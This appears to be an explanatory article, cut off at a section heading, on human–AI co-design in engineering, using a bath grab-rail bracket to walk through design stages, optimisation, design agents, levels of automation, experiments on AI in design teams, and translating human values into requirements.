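# Human–AI Co-Design in Engineering and the Future Role of Human Designers

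## Engineering design and the AI systems that take part in it

Engineering design means deciding what an artefact should do and what form will let it do that. It produces a plan, which can include drawings, a computer model, equations or a list of instructions. Brey (2022), in *Understanding Engineering Design and Its Social, Political, and Moral Dimensions*, adds that engineers, unlike potters or painters, develop such plans by applying science, mathematics and a body of engineering knowledge. AI systems now propose shapes, write computer models of parts, run simulations and revise designs based on the results. Human–AI co-design is design in which people and AI systems both make decisions that shape the result. "Co-design" also has an older meaning, designing together with the people affected, which is less ambiguously called "participatory design".

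People proposed sharing work with computers before computers could do much of it. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed in "Man-Computer Symbiosis" that people set the goals and judge the results while computers do the routine work in between. Three years later Ivan Sutherland, then a doctoral student at MIT, presented Sketchpad, a program that let a person draw on a screen with a light pen and set rules, such as that two lines must be parallel, which the program then enforced. Programs that search for designs are about as old as programs for drawing them. Also in 1963, IBM's research journal published an account of a program that searched by itself for logic circuits able to recognise printed characters.

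This kind of searching took longer to reach ordinary engineering. Topology optimisation emerged in the late 1980s, evolutionary methods spread in the 1990s, and neural networks trained on earlier designs followed in the 2010s. For each, a person had to prepare the problem in the one form the program accepted. Agents built on large language models loosened that requirement in the 2020s, because one system can read a request in plain English, write the computer model, start the simulation and respond to the results. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late 2026 such an agent had redesigned a medical stent using about 1650 adjustable values.

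### From a need to an approved design

A bracket that fixes a grab rail to the wall beside a bath is simple enough to follow through all the stages.

Design begins with framing the problem. Suppose the manager of a care home reports that residents slip when they climb out of the bath. The solution might be a rail, a different bath, a rougher floor or another member of staff, so choosing the rail is already a design decision. The brief states what the design is for, but not yet precisely. The requirements turn the brief into things an engineer can test. For example, the bracket that holds the rail must support 1,500 newtons (about the weight of a 150 kg person), bend no more than 2 mm, survive years of damp and leave room for a hand. At the concept stage, the designer looks for different ways of doing this, such as a folded steel plate, a cast aluminium arm or a tube with a flange, and picks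 one. Detailed design fixes every dimension, the material, the screws and the workshop drawings. Verification checks the design against the requirements by calculation, by simulation and by hanging a load on a real bracket. At approval, a named person decides that the evidence is good enough to go ahead.

Textbooks divide the design process differently. Brey follows a standard account by Gerhard Pahl, Wolfgang Beitz and co-authors, which has five phases: product planning, task clarification, conceptual design, embodiment design (the general layout and the rough form of the components) and detail design. Brey criticizes the scheme for barely covering testing, although engineers test at almost any stage. The scheme does require designers to go back to earlier phases, which matters more than exactly how the phases are divided.

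### Why the problem changes while people solve it

Although the stages are listed in order, designers can rarely settle the whole problem before they start solving it. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon explained why in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), using the example of an architect designing a house. At the start, the architect has no definite test for whether a proposal is right, and nobody can list all the possible structures and materials. The client supplies a few needs and a budget, and most other requirements emerge during the work. For example, the architect may remember only when designing the heating system that the house should stay at 70 °F when it is −5 °F outside. The overall problem is ill structured even though each small task is well structured while the architect works on it. A late choice can also violate an early requirement that everyone has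 forgotten.

Simon concluded that problems are ill structured until someone prepares them for a solver. He considered this encouraging for AI, because he thought a machine could design a house without any new kind of reasoning if it alternated between solving a small formal problem and recalling further considerations from a large memory. A language model with a solver attached fits that description fairly well.

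The philosopher Donald Schön described a change that goes deeper than remembering one more requirement. In *Design as a Reflective Conversation with the Situation*, a chapter of a 1983 book, an architecture student called Petra is stuck because the shape of a school building will not fit its sloping site. Her teacher, Quist, drops that problem and instead imposes the parallel lines of her L-shaped classrooms on the slope. The ground falls by at most 15 feet across the three classrooms, so they can step down in intervals of 5 feet, and the steps turn out to create sheltered nooks about as high as a child. Nobody had asked for nooks, but they became a reason to keep the layout, and a gallery that Petra had treated as a passage became the main feature. Schön later told Bennett (1996), in *Reflective Conversation with Materials*, that "There is no direct path between the designer's intention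 and the outcome." In his phrase, the situation "talks back", meaning that a move has consequences the designer did not intend, and the designer then judges the whole design afresh.

One teacher and one student are weak evidence for a general claim. In *Creativity in the design process*, Dorst and Cross (2001) asked nine industrial designers, each with at least five years of experience, to think aloud while spending two and a half hours designing a litter system for a Dutch train. Each interpreted the assignment differently. One considered replacing the bins with a hole in the floor, was shocked to learn that the train's toilets already worked that way, and decided to change the toilets too. Dorst and Cross call the common pattern the co-evolution of problem and solution, a model they took from earlier work in computing. The designer finds some structure in the problem, sketches a partial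 solution from it, uses the sketch to rethink the problem, and repeats this until the problem and solution match. The model "remains highly influential", according to *Problem–solution co-evolution research in the DRS conference community (2001-2025)*, a review of papers from the Design Research Society's conferences.

The evidence comes from only nine people working on one deliberately open task. A good deal of engineering is what Brey calls routine design, where the variables and their ranges are known beforehand, and there is presumably less to reframe in the tenth version of a pump housing. But even the bracket problem may need reframing. Suppose the engineer finds that the wall beside the bath is thin plasterboard and that no bracket will hold in it. A floor-to-ceiling pole might work instead, in which case the solution doesn't have to involve the wall. *Rationality and Creativity in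 Engineering Design*, in A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology, argues that design cannot consist only of choosing the best means to a given end, since the end itself may need adjusting and somebody has to generate the options.

### The formal design problem

A computer can search for a design only after someone has written the problem down. Computer-aided design (CAD) software holds the shape of a part as a model made of features, such as a plate, a hole or a rounded edge, each with its dimensions. When a dimension changes, the software rebuilds the shape. The geometry parametrisation is the list of values that a person or program may change in the model. The design space is the set of all designs that the chosen description allows. If the list for the bracket holds only the depth and width of one arm, no search will find a bracket with two arms.

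Finite-element simulation predicts how the part will behave. The software divides the shape into thousands of small blocks, called elements, and works out how each resists deformation. It then solves one large system of equations, KU = F, where K describes the stiffness of the whole part, U is the unknown movement of every point and F lists the loads. From the movements, it calculates the stresses. Whether the simulation tests the right thing depends on its set-up, which consists of the loads, materials, supports and measurements. For example, an engineer who clamps the back of the bracket rigidly is assuming that the wall behind it doesn't give at all.

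The design problem is then

minimise f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0.

Here x is the list of values that defines one design. The objective f is the quantity to minimize, such as mass or cost. A quantity to maximize is given a minus sign. The constraints g are limits that a design must meet regardless of its objective value, each written so that zero or less means the limit is met.

The arm of the bracket can be modelled as a flat steel bar that sticks out 80 mm from the wall and carries 1,500 newtons at its tip. The greatest bending stress in a bar of width w and depth d is 6 × 1,500 × 80 / (wd²). The stress limit is 125 megapascals, half the stress at which ordinary mild steel begins to deform permanently. If the engineer fixes the width at 40 mm, the constraint on depth is g(d) = 18,000/d² − 125 ≤ 0, which holds when d is at least 12 mm. Mass grows with depth, so the lightest bar that meets the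 limit is 12 mm deep.

Now free the width as well. Mass grows with w times d but strength with w times d², so depth is the better bargain. A bar 48 mm deep and 2.5 mm wide carries the same load at the same stress for a quarter of the mass, and a deeper, thinner one is lighter still. The search heads for the thinnest blade that the design space allows. This is the correct solution of the problem as stated and a terrible thing to install beside a bath. (It might also buckle sideways, which the formula leaves out.)

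The design variables x, the objective f and the constraints g all come from outside the mathematics. The engineer chooses x by choosing the parametrisation. The client and the engineer choose f, more or less openly, when they agree on what counts as better. The constraints g come from standards, the requirements list and whichever people were consulted. An AI system can draft all three, but a person still has to accept the draft.

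### Four kinds of system that produce designs

*Optimize Any Topology* (2025) defines topology optimisation as the search for the best distribution of a limited amount of material within a given space. The usual method divides the space into elements and gives each a density between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid), so x, the list of densities, may hold many thousands of numbers. The objective is usually to minimise compliance, the inverse of stiffness. *SOPTX* (2025), a software framework for such problems, writes the constraint as the volume used minus the volume allowed, which must be zero or less. To discourage intermediate densities, the method makes stiffness depend on a power of the density. With a power of three, an element of density one half uses half the material of a solid element but gives only an eighth of the stiffness. The program solves the finite-element equations, computes how much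 each element's density affects the compliance, moves material to where it reduces compliance most, and repeats. *TopoMamba* (2026) notes that each update usually requires a new finite-element analysis, which takes up most of the computing time.

The person provides the specification, which in *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) records the dimensions of the space, the units, the elastic properties of the material, the fraction of the volume to fill, the supports, the loads, any regions to leave alone, the resolution and, if wanted, a minimum feature size. That system handles only one load case, so a bracket optimised for a downward pull alone may have no material where a sideways pull would need it.

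Evolutionary search starts with a population of designs, scores each one, keeps the better ones, and makes new candidates by mixing their values (crossover) and changing a few at random (mutation). It needs no derivatives, so it can handle noisy scores and non-numerical choices, such as steel or aluminium. But it needs many evaluations, which is a serious problem when one simulation takes hours. A person has to decide how a list of values encodes a design and how to score the design. When there are several objectives, the search returns a set of designs, none better than another on every objective, and a person has to choose among them.

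Learned generative models avoid most of the search by training on existing designs and then producing new ones for specified conditions. *Diffusion Transformers with Hybrid Conditioning for Structural Optimization* (2026) uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise step by step into a plausible sample. *TopoMamba* trains a different kind of network, guided by the relation between loads and supports. After training, generating a new design takes very little computation. A person must supply suitable examples and the conditions for each new case, then check the result, because a shape that resembles good structures can still lack a thin link needed to carry the load.

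A design agent is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that proposes designs, uses tools such as CAD and simulation, and revises its proposals over many steps. Chandrasekhar, Barkley and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Engineering Skills*, published a library of 33 packages of instructions and programs for such agents. Their main rule is that the language model chooses the method and links the tools together, while ordinary programs do the computing. The rule is meant to prevent mistakes that agents make on their own, such as arithmetic errors, wrong units, formulas used outside their valid range, and confident but unsupported answers. Some of the tools are learned models, but where a published method let a learned model accept designs, the library uses a physics calculation for that decision instead. It is unknown whether agents do better with the library than without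 it, because Chandrasekhar and colleagues left that comparison to later work. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) addresses the same weakness differently, by giving finite-element results back to agents that write CAD models.

Agents need less preparation than the other systems, but they still need some. Chandrasekhar and colleagues have the agent ask the engineer for the few inputs that would change the decision, such as load cases, minimum wall thickness and certification level, and use defaults for the rest. Somebody must also provide sound tools. In the stent project of Starostina and colleagues, a person still wrote the simulation set-up.

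### Creative designs, good outcomes and good processes

A creative design is both novel and useful, and the train study shows why both matter. Five design teachers rated the nine concepts from 1 to 10. Concept 8 came second for creativity, with 6.8, but last in the overall judgement, with 3.4. The two ratings correlated at only 0.32 across all nine concepts, but at 0.8 without concept 8. So the judges mostly liked the creative designs, but novelty alone did not earn a high overall rating. Novelty also depends on who judges it. All nine designers thought of collecting newspapers separately, and all nine considered the idea original. Dorst and Cross suspect that it was an easy step, given how often newspapers came up in the information the designers had.

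The word "useful" does not specify who benefits. Outcome values are what people care about in the finished artefact, such as safety, access, privacy or environmental impact. Brey points out that a product can do its job and meet every requirement yet still harm health or the environment, because nobody included either in the requirements. Process values are what people care about in how a design is made, such as agency, understanding, participation and accountability.

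The design process and its outcome can fail independently. Suppose the care home's residents help choose the rail, and the engineer understands every dimension of the bracket and is named as responsible for it. Everyone likes the nickel finish, but it gives some residents a rash. The outcome is bad even though the process was sound. Now suppose an agent spends an afternoon designing a bracket that is strong, cheap, comfortable and harmless to the skin. No resident had a say in it, and the engineer who approved it cannot explain the shape of its arm. Here the process failed, although the bracket hurts nobody and no test of it will reveal the failure.

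## Deciding which design work to give to the AI

The agent that designed a bracket in an afternoon did all the work between the brief and the signature. The care home could have divided the job differently. At each stage a person can work alone, the AI can work alone, or both can contribute, and if both contribute, somebody has to settle who proposes and who decides. For the bracket, a sensible first division might be this:

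| Stage | Who proposes | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the problem | Manager, residents and engineer | The same people | The agent has never seen the bathroom |
| Requirements | Agent drafts a list from the brief and the standards | Engineer, after asking the residents | Later stages rarely reveal a requirement that everyone forgot |
| Concept | Engineer and agent, separately at first | Engineer | The options differ in ways that no single score captures |
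| Detailed design | Agent | Agent, within limits the engineer has set | Simulation exposes a poor dimension in minutes |
| Verification | Agent runs the calculations, a technician hangs the load | Engineer | The agent should not mark its own work |
| Approval | Named engineer | Named engineer | Someone must answer for the result |

The rows differ mainly in how soon and how easily a mistake shows up. A part with the wrong thickness fails the next simulation, but a rail can pass every later test even if the residents needed a pole. The row for concepts has some support from *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment at Procter & Gamble in which AI raised the quality of ideas and human judgement remained valuable for choosing among them.

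### Levels of automation

The table does not specify the degree of automation. "The agent does the detailed design" could mean that it suggests a thickness, or that it sends drawings to the workshop overnight. People who study cockpits and control rooms worked on this problem long before language models. The classic answer, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), divides a task into four functions, each of which can be automated to a different degree. For the bracket, information acquisition means looking up the properties of steel and the standard for grab rails. Information analysis means running the simulation and comparing the stress with the limit. Decision selection means choosing a thickness, and action implementation means changing the CAD model or ordering the part.

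For decisions and actions, they use a ten-level scale that goes back to work by Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978. At level 1, the person does everything. At level 2 the computer lists the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out the recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within a set time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, then always reports to the person at level 7, reports only if asked at level 8, and reports only if its own program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person. If an engineer is away and doesn't respond, an order waits at level 5 but goes through at level 6 once the time runs out.

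A firm could therefore let an agent look up data and run simulations with no supervision, choose dimensions at level 7, and order steel at level 5. Parasuraman and colleagues would judge this arrangement mainly by how it affects the remaining people's performance, then by how reliable the automation is and how serious a wrong outcome would be. They warn that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can require people to coordinate in new ways. For example, an engineer who no longer draws has to write instructions and read reports.

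The scale ties every gain for the computer to a loss for the person. This is right for a decision that only one of them can make, but wrong for much of engineering. For example, a finite-element program does all the arithmetic, yet the engineer has more control over the stress in the part than before.

### Tool, partner or guide

The scale also applies only to tasks that someone has already set. In *Focus and Modality*, McComb, Boatwright and Cagan (2023) classify AI roles by whether the AI acts unprompted and whether it works on the design or on the way the team designs. An AI tool works on the design when asked, for example by suggesting a finer division of a part into elements, while an AI partner does so unprompted. AI analytics answers questions about the team's process on request, while an AI guide watches that process and steps in unprompted. One system can fill several of these roles.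 In the bathroom job, the same agent could compute a stress on request, move a screw hole after detecting that it would hit a pipe, and remind the engineer that nobody has told the manager about the plasterboard.

The guide is the least familiar of these. McComb and colleagues describe an experiment on it in which teams designed fleets of delivery drones and the plans for operating them, with either a person or an AI managing the process. The researchers had trained the AI on the behaviour of good and bad teams. When a team's messages or design changes drifted too far from the preferred pattern, the AI sent the relevant members a ready-made suggestion. The human managers saw the same data and chose from the same suggestions. Teams did about equally well under either. But the human managers could not write their own messages, which may be most of what makes a good manager useful.

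### Five dimensions for working with agents

A more recent scheme has design agents in mind from the start. Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and colleagues (2025), in *Imagining Design Workflows in Agentic AI Futures*, showed ten designers a set of story cards about a team that is designing a hiking app with an imaginary agent called Idy, and asked what Idy should do. From the answers they drew five dimensions, and they place the person and the agent separately on each. Their example of organising a collection of sketches and pictures comes out like this:

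| Dimension | Range | Designer | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | Mundane, analytical, creative | Mundane | Analytical |
| Degree of collaboration | Individual, coordinated, collaborative | Coordinated | Collaborative |
| Creative agency | Low, medium, high | Low | Medium |
| Responsibility | Minimal, moderate, high | Moderate | High |
| Involvement | Passive, neutral, active | Passive | Active |

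In their example of gathering the client's requirements, the designer takes an active part and has high creative agency, while the agent listens, writes the summary and has little creative agency.

It is useful to separate creative agency from involvement, because an agent can do a lot of work without shaping the result. In the diagram, the agent scores higher than the designer on responsibility, which is odd because a high score means full accountability for decisions and results. An agent that loses the sketches can't pay for them or lose a licence, so the designer or the firm is still accountable.

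The evidence for the scheme is also thin. Seven of the ten participants had research job titles, all ten worked in the UK, and Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues have not yet tested the framework on real projects. The participants were happy to have an agent interrupt with ideas while they explored, but wanted more control later, when they had a plan and a deadline. The table for the bracket does the opposite, giving the agent the most freedom in detailed design. This is probably because an engineer can use a simulation to find out that a plate is too thin, whereas an app designer can't use one to find out that the icons are wrong.

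### When AI joined engineering teams

Two experiments involving Carnegie Mellon University researchers put AI into engineering teams and then changed the problem partway through. In the earlier one, described in *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams* (Zhang, Raina and colleagues, 2021), teams designed trusses, the frameworks of straight bars found in many railway bridges. Some teams had help from a deep-learning system and others worked without it. The system came out of work in which an AI learned design strategies from human designers' data, as Cosmos reported in *AI learns to design*. According to McComb and colleagues, it could design bridges better than people.

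The AI helped the weaker teams at first, before the problem changed, but hurt the stronger teams throughout. If the AI really was better than people at this task, the stronger teams probably also did worse with it than it would have done alone.

It is less clear why the strong teams' performance dropped, and the explanations so far are still guesses. Zhang and colleagues report that the AI lowered the mental demand on them and gave them an "illusion of success". McComb and colleagues say that the better designers became lethargic and relied on the AI more than on their own insight. But Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams*, a short summary of the same work, attributes the drop to cognitive overload, which is nearly the opposite of low mental demand.

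*Decoding the agility of artificial intelligence-assisted human design teams* (2022), however, reports a large experiment in which teams with AI coordinated, performed, and adapted to disruptions better. The AI did part of the work, and people spent the time they saved on handling information and exploring more designs. According to the paper, these benefits depend on the AI being "appropriately interfaced", a vague phrase for what may be the main difference between this result and the earlier one, in which AI hurt teams.

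*Adaptation Through Communication* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2024), the other experiment in which the problem changed, made the AI a member of the team. It compared teams of five people with teams of three people and two AI teammates, again on a complex design task with drones. Each AI teammate did a specialised job and could change the design as it developed, with or without being asked. Halfway through, the market conditions changed, which gave the teams a problem the AI teammates had not been explicitly trained for. The hybrid teams made about as much profit as the human teams before and after the change, but they had more trouble with coordination and communication afterwards.

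Failing to find a difference in profit is weaker than evidence that there is none, so an employer cannot be sure from this result that a team with two fewer people would be as profitable. The comparison also included no AI-only team, so it cannot show what the three people added.

*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) found the same coordination trouble in 1,482 sessions with simulated people. A single agent scored 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one kind of mixed team in a plain shared workspace scored 0.69, so the extra help did not improve the score. Adding structure, such as a shared memory and approval steps, raised the score of another kind of team by 0.13. The total amount of work hardly changed, but the simulated people did more of it. Real engineers may not follow approval steps as faithfully as the simulated people did.

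The AI systems in the truss and drone-fleet studies, each of which had learned to work on a particular kind of problem, are now outdated. In November 2025, *A Multidisciplinary Design and Optimization (MDO) Agent Driven by Large Language Models* (2025) described an agent that, under human oversight, went from a natural-language request to a concept, a CAD model and then a checked and optimised part. Its test cases were a turbine blade, a machine-tool column and a heat sink. In *Engineering.ai* (2025), a "Chief Engineer" agent coordinates other agents for aerodynamics, structures, acoustics and optimisation. The stent agent of Starostina and colleagues followed within about a year.

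An engineer can tell agents like these about a new market or a thin wall in one sentence, so they probably have less trouble after an abrupt change than older systems did. The complacency of strong designers, if that was the cause, may well have grown, since they have more reason to relax when the agent is better.

There is a little evidence that strong designers still gain less from AI. In *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration in E-Textile Design* (2026), designers placed bend sensors on a garment to detect shoulder motion. A novice working with a language model chose the same placement as an experienced designer working alone. The experienced designer benefited less from the model, perhaps because its suggestions clashed with ideas that were already well formed. But very few designers took part, and the novice had already practised the task without AI.

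### Measured against the better of the two

Experiments with only a few teams can give conflicting results, so it helps to pool them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks as different as reading scans and writing text, the paper uses Hedges' g, which is the number of standard deviations between two average scores, corrected for small samples.

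The human–AI combinations did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. So AI usually helped people, but on the measures the researchers chose, using only the stronger of the two would have been better on average.

That average covers two very different situations. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One of the experiments shows both patterns with the same interface and the same pool of participants:

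| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems, the person saw the AI's answer and then made the final choice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong times. This hypothesis fits the data, but it is hard to reconcile with the truss study, where the strong teams were the ones that did worse with AI.

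Most of these experiments asked people to choose between fixed options, which is a small part of design. When the task was to create something, humans and AI together outperformed the better of the two working alone by 0.19. When the task was to choose, they did worse by 0.27. The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

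Nearly all of that predates capable language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. Their October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. Humans and AI together did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the results support the second figure, because most experimenters still don't measure the AI alone.

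The newer analysis found better results where people and AI handled different sub-tasks. It also found that people gained more from an AI that explained its answers, whereas the 2024 analysis found no effect of explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues say that comparisons like these between different experiments cannot establish causes, and their checks covered only 30 papers at each step. The main result is more believable because it matches the 2024 result and comes from almost entirely different studies.

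### The two-comparison test

An average over other people's experiments does not tell a firm whether to keep its own arrangement. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, turn the comparison into a rule for that decision. Let T be the result of a task when the person and the agent do it together, Y_H the result the person would have got alone, and Y_A the result the agent would have got alone. The average gains are

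Δ_H = E[T − Y_H] and Δ_A = E[T − Y_A],

where E means the average over tasks. The firm should keep the joint workflow only if Δ_H > δ_H and Δ_A > δ_A. The two δs are the smallest improvements worth having, and the firm can set them to zero.

A firm running the joint workflow sees only T. Finding Y_H requires an engineer to redo the task without the agent, and finding Y_A requires the agent to redo it without the engineer. Khosravi and Huo propose running all three versions on a small pilot set, then choosing later tasks at random for these replays. Each task gets a separate probability for each kind of replay. That probability is higher when the missing result is harder to predict and when the comparison that uses it looks closer to failing. It falls with the square root of the replay's cost, so a replay that costs four times as much is half as likely, other things being equal.

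In simulations where one comparison was clearly harder to settle, this method established that the workflow beat both alternatives in 77.1% of runs, against 65.1% for a standard way of allocating the same budget. When the comparisons were about equally hard, it did worse, at 39.1% against 44.4%.

The data comparing humans alone, AI alone, and the two together on the same cases come from medicine. Khosravi and Huo reanalysed 8,723 readings of chest X-rays and possible melanomas in six settings. In all six, clinicians with AI scored better than clinicians alone and worse than the AI alone, though in two settings the gain over clinicians alone was too small to distinguish from zero. For possible melanomas, AI support raised the clinicians' score by 0.084 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they still scored 0.021 below the AI alone.

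On one coding benchmark, an AI agent alone passed 0.67% of the tasks, people alone passed 18.89%, and the two together passed 31.11%. Working together seems clearly better than either working alone. But these are overall rates without matched results for each task, and the benchmark's makers designed it for collaboration.

The clinician reading an X-ray gives a probability for a diagnosis, whereas the engineer designing a bracket can change the design, run another simulation or hang a weight on the bracket. Because of this difference, the clinical failures don't show that engineers with agents will also fail the test, but they do show how a firm could go wrong by measuring only whether its engineers improved.

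### A worked example with invented numbers

In an invented example, a firm runs 100 bracket tasks in three ways. The engineer alone produces a sound design in 70% of the tasks, and the agent alone does so in 80%. When each makes a design and the engineer picks one, the chosen design is sound in 76%.

The agent alone would produce 80 sound designs in every hundred, four more than the 76 it produces with an engineer. The manager compares 76 only with the 70 produced without AI, and correctly reports that AI has improved the engineering. That comparison is misleading because it leaves out that the firm is paying for an engineer whose involvement lowers the number of sound designs.

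Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, both designs are sound in 60, only the agent's in 20, only the engineer's in 10, and neither in 10. The engineer's choice matters only in the 30 tasks with exactly one sound design. An engineer who always chose correctly would end up with 90 sound designs, while one who always took the agent's design would end up with 80. To get 76, the engineer must have chosen correctly in 16 of the 30 tasks, just one more than guessing would give on average. Beating the agent would take at least 21 correct choices.

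Besides keeping the arrangement or removing the engineer, the firm could settle the 30 disagreements with a simulation or a load test instead of by eye. It could also give the engineer and the agent different parts of the job, but the evidence for this is thin. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis had assigned separate sub-tasks in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance.

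Even without such a fix, the joint workflow may be worth keeping, because the percentages give every unsound design the same weight. Suppose an ordinary flaw costs £1,000 to put right and a bracket that breaks under a resident costs £100,000. If 4 of the agent's 20 unsound designs are dangerous, the 20 cost £416,000 in total. If the engineer lets more ordinary flaws through but catches most of the dangerous ones, so that only 1 of 24 unsound designs is dangerous, the total is £123,000. Vaccaro and colleagues made this point in 2024 about radiology and bail decisions, where a few rare errors can outweigh a better average. The firm has to check that its engineer does catch the dangerous flaws, rather than assume so because the engineer is human.

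Accountability can change which comparison matters. Where the law reserves the decision for a licensed engineer, the firm cannot use the agent alone, so it must choose between the options that scored 76 and 70. The agent's score of 80 is still useful because it shows how much performance is lost by involving the engineer in the present way, and that another way might lose less.

A firm may also accept 76 sound designs per hundred, four fewer than it could otherwise get, so that a junior engineer learns the work and can later tell a good bracket from a bad one. This is worthwhile only if the junior does learn, and *AutoAnalysis* states that its estimates don't establish effects on learning or on keeping skills. The firm would have to find out for itself, for instance by having the junior design a few brackets without the agent every month. Those brackets would also supply some of the person-alone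 results that the two-comparison test needs.

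## Turning human values into design requirements

Before a firm can count sound brackets, somebody has to decide what makes a bracket sound. That decision depends partly on physics and standards and partly on what people want, which they seldom express as measurements. For example, a resident of the care home may tell the engineer that she wants to bathe without a nurse in the room. Someone has to translate that wish into measurable requirements before an agent can optimise a bracket for it.

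*Design for values* (van de Poel, 2024) sets out the usual procedure. Designers identify whom the product will affect, find out what those people value, define the values, turn them into requirements, deal with conflicts, test prototypes, and monitor the product once it is in use. Direct stakeholders use or handle the product, as the residents and nurses do. Indirect stakeholders are affected by it without using or handling it, such as a daughter who worries about falls, or the tenant on the other side of the wall. Designers easily overlook indirect stakeholders, and an agent that knows the job only from the manager's email will probably overlook them too.

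Asking people what they value does not settle what to build. If some residents want the bathroom with the good rail kept for their own nationality, the engineer learns what matters to them but gets no good reason to do it. Van de Poel therefore counts something as a value only if people have reason to value it, and wants stakeholders and designers to examine the candidates together so that the designer does not simply overrule everyone. Critics have objected that this kind of approach lacks a moral theory and that it assumes universal values. Van de Poel replies that designers have to work amid moral disagreement and so should not commit to one theory. That seems right, but it leaves open who decides when the discussion fails.

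### From a value to a number

Van de Poel's tool for the translation is the values hierarchy, which has three levels. A value is the most general statement of what is worth having. A norm says what respecting the value means in a particular setting. A design requirement says what the product must do or be. The engineer can add a fourth level for the limits that a search program will enforce. With invented numbers, the rail might come out like this:

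| Level | For the grab rail | What this step leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Dignity | Nothing yet, but nobody can build to it |
| Norm | Residents can get out of the bath without help | How the rail looks, and who else is in the room |
| Requirement | In a trial with wet hands, 90% of residents stand up using the rail | Residents too ill to join the trial, and whether anyone was frightened |
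| Limit on the geometry | Grip 30 to 40 mm across, at least 40 mm from the wall | Hands that cannot close around any tube of that size |

A requirement is adequate if the designs that meet it also respect the norm. The requirement in the last row fails this test if many residents have severe arthritis, and the right-hand column is meant to expose such failures. The type of system searching for designs also matters, because a topology optimiser can use only the last row, whereas an agent built on a language model can read the whole table and point out that a lever might suit some residents better than a tube.

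The engineer can also work up the hierarchy by asking what each requirement is for. The 1,500-newton load, for example, is meant to prevent falls, which serves safety. If nobody can say what a requirement is for, it may be left over from an earlier job. Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* includes a suggestion from a session with van de Poel to record the translations in a living online document, so that a small team can still account for its decisions to people who were not present.

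Before specifying a value, the designers have to decide what they mean by it. Suppose the care home adds a fall sensor to the bathroom and everyone agrees that it should respect privacy. Van de Poel distinguishes three conceptions of privacy, and each leads to a different sensor. If privacy is secrecy, the sensor should collect as little data as possible and delete it soon. If privacy is control, the resident needs a way to choose who receives the data and to change that choice later. If privacy means that information should flow only where people consider it appropriate, the nurse may get the alarm but the insurer may not. An agent told to "protect privacy" would have to pick one of these conceptions, perhaps without telling anyone.

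### Ways of bringing people in

Batya Friedman and colleagues developed the best-known version of this procedure, value sensitive design, in the field of human–computer interaction. Umbrello (2022), in *The Role of Engineers in Harmonising Human Values for AI Systems Design*, describes its three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, designers identify stakeholders, working definitions of their values and likely tensions, mostly by reasoning. In the empirical investigation, they ask the stakeholders. In the technical investigation, they examine how particular features support or hinder the values. Designers can run the three in any order and repeat them, since interviews or a prototype may lead them to revise earlier conclusions. The approach includes 17 methods, from interviews to cards that prompt designers to imagine long-term effects, and Umbrello stresses that it should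 supplement ordinary engineering practice.

Participatory design goes further by involving stakeholders in the design work as well as in defining the problem. The residents would try foam mock-ups, move the rail up and down the wall and reject a shape that the engineer likes. Design agents could make this easier by turning a resident's remark into a revised model before the meeting ends. They could also make participation superficial if the residents only choose between three pictures that the agent prepared from someone else's brief.

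The engineering association IEEE (2021) turned much of this thinking into a standard, IEEE 7000. The international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), has five processes:

- exploring how and where people will use the system
- eliciting ethical values and ranking them
- defining ethical requirements
- designing according to ethical risk
- managing transparency

Traceability links them by letting a reader follow a value through to the feature that serves it. The standard covers AI systems as well as other products. It is voluntary, and following it does not guarantee that a product is legal. ISO/IEC/IEEE acknowledge that it also gives no specific guidance on how to design algorithms for values such as fairness and privacy. A firm that follows the standard will know what it promised and to whom, but must still work out how to design a product that fulfills those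 promises.

*The 10 Principles of Value-based Engineering* (Spiekermann, 2023) reports evidence that structured questions help at the start. Participants think about a product through three ethical theories. For the rail, they would ask what would happen if every bathroom had one, how it would affect the character and habits of residents and nurses, and which duties nobody should breach, such as not exposing a person to strangers. In three case studies at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, each participant found 16 to 19 values on average, about 10 of them negative. Ordinary product roadmaps covered four to seven values, hardly any of them negative. The theories seem to draw out different values, as *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) also found. But Spiekermann was vice chair of the group that wrote IEEE 7000, and a count of values does not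 show that the extra ones were important or that any product improved.

That last gap exists across the whole field. According to van de Poel, there are few good examples of projects that designed for several values from start to finish and then had the results systematically evaluated.

### A weight, a constraint or a human choice

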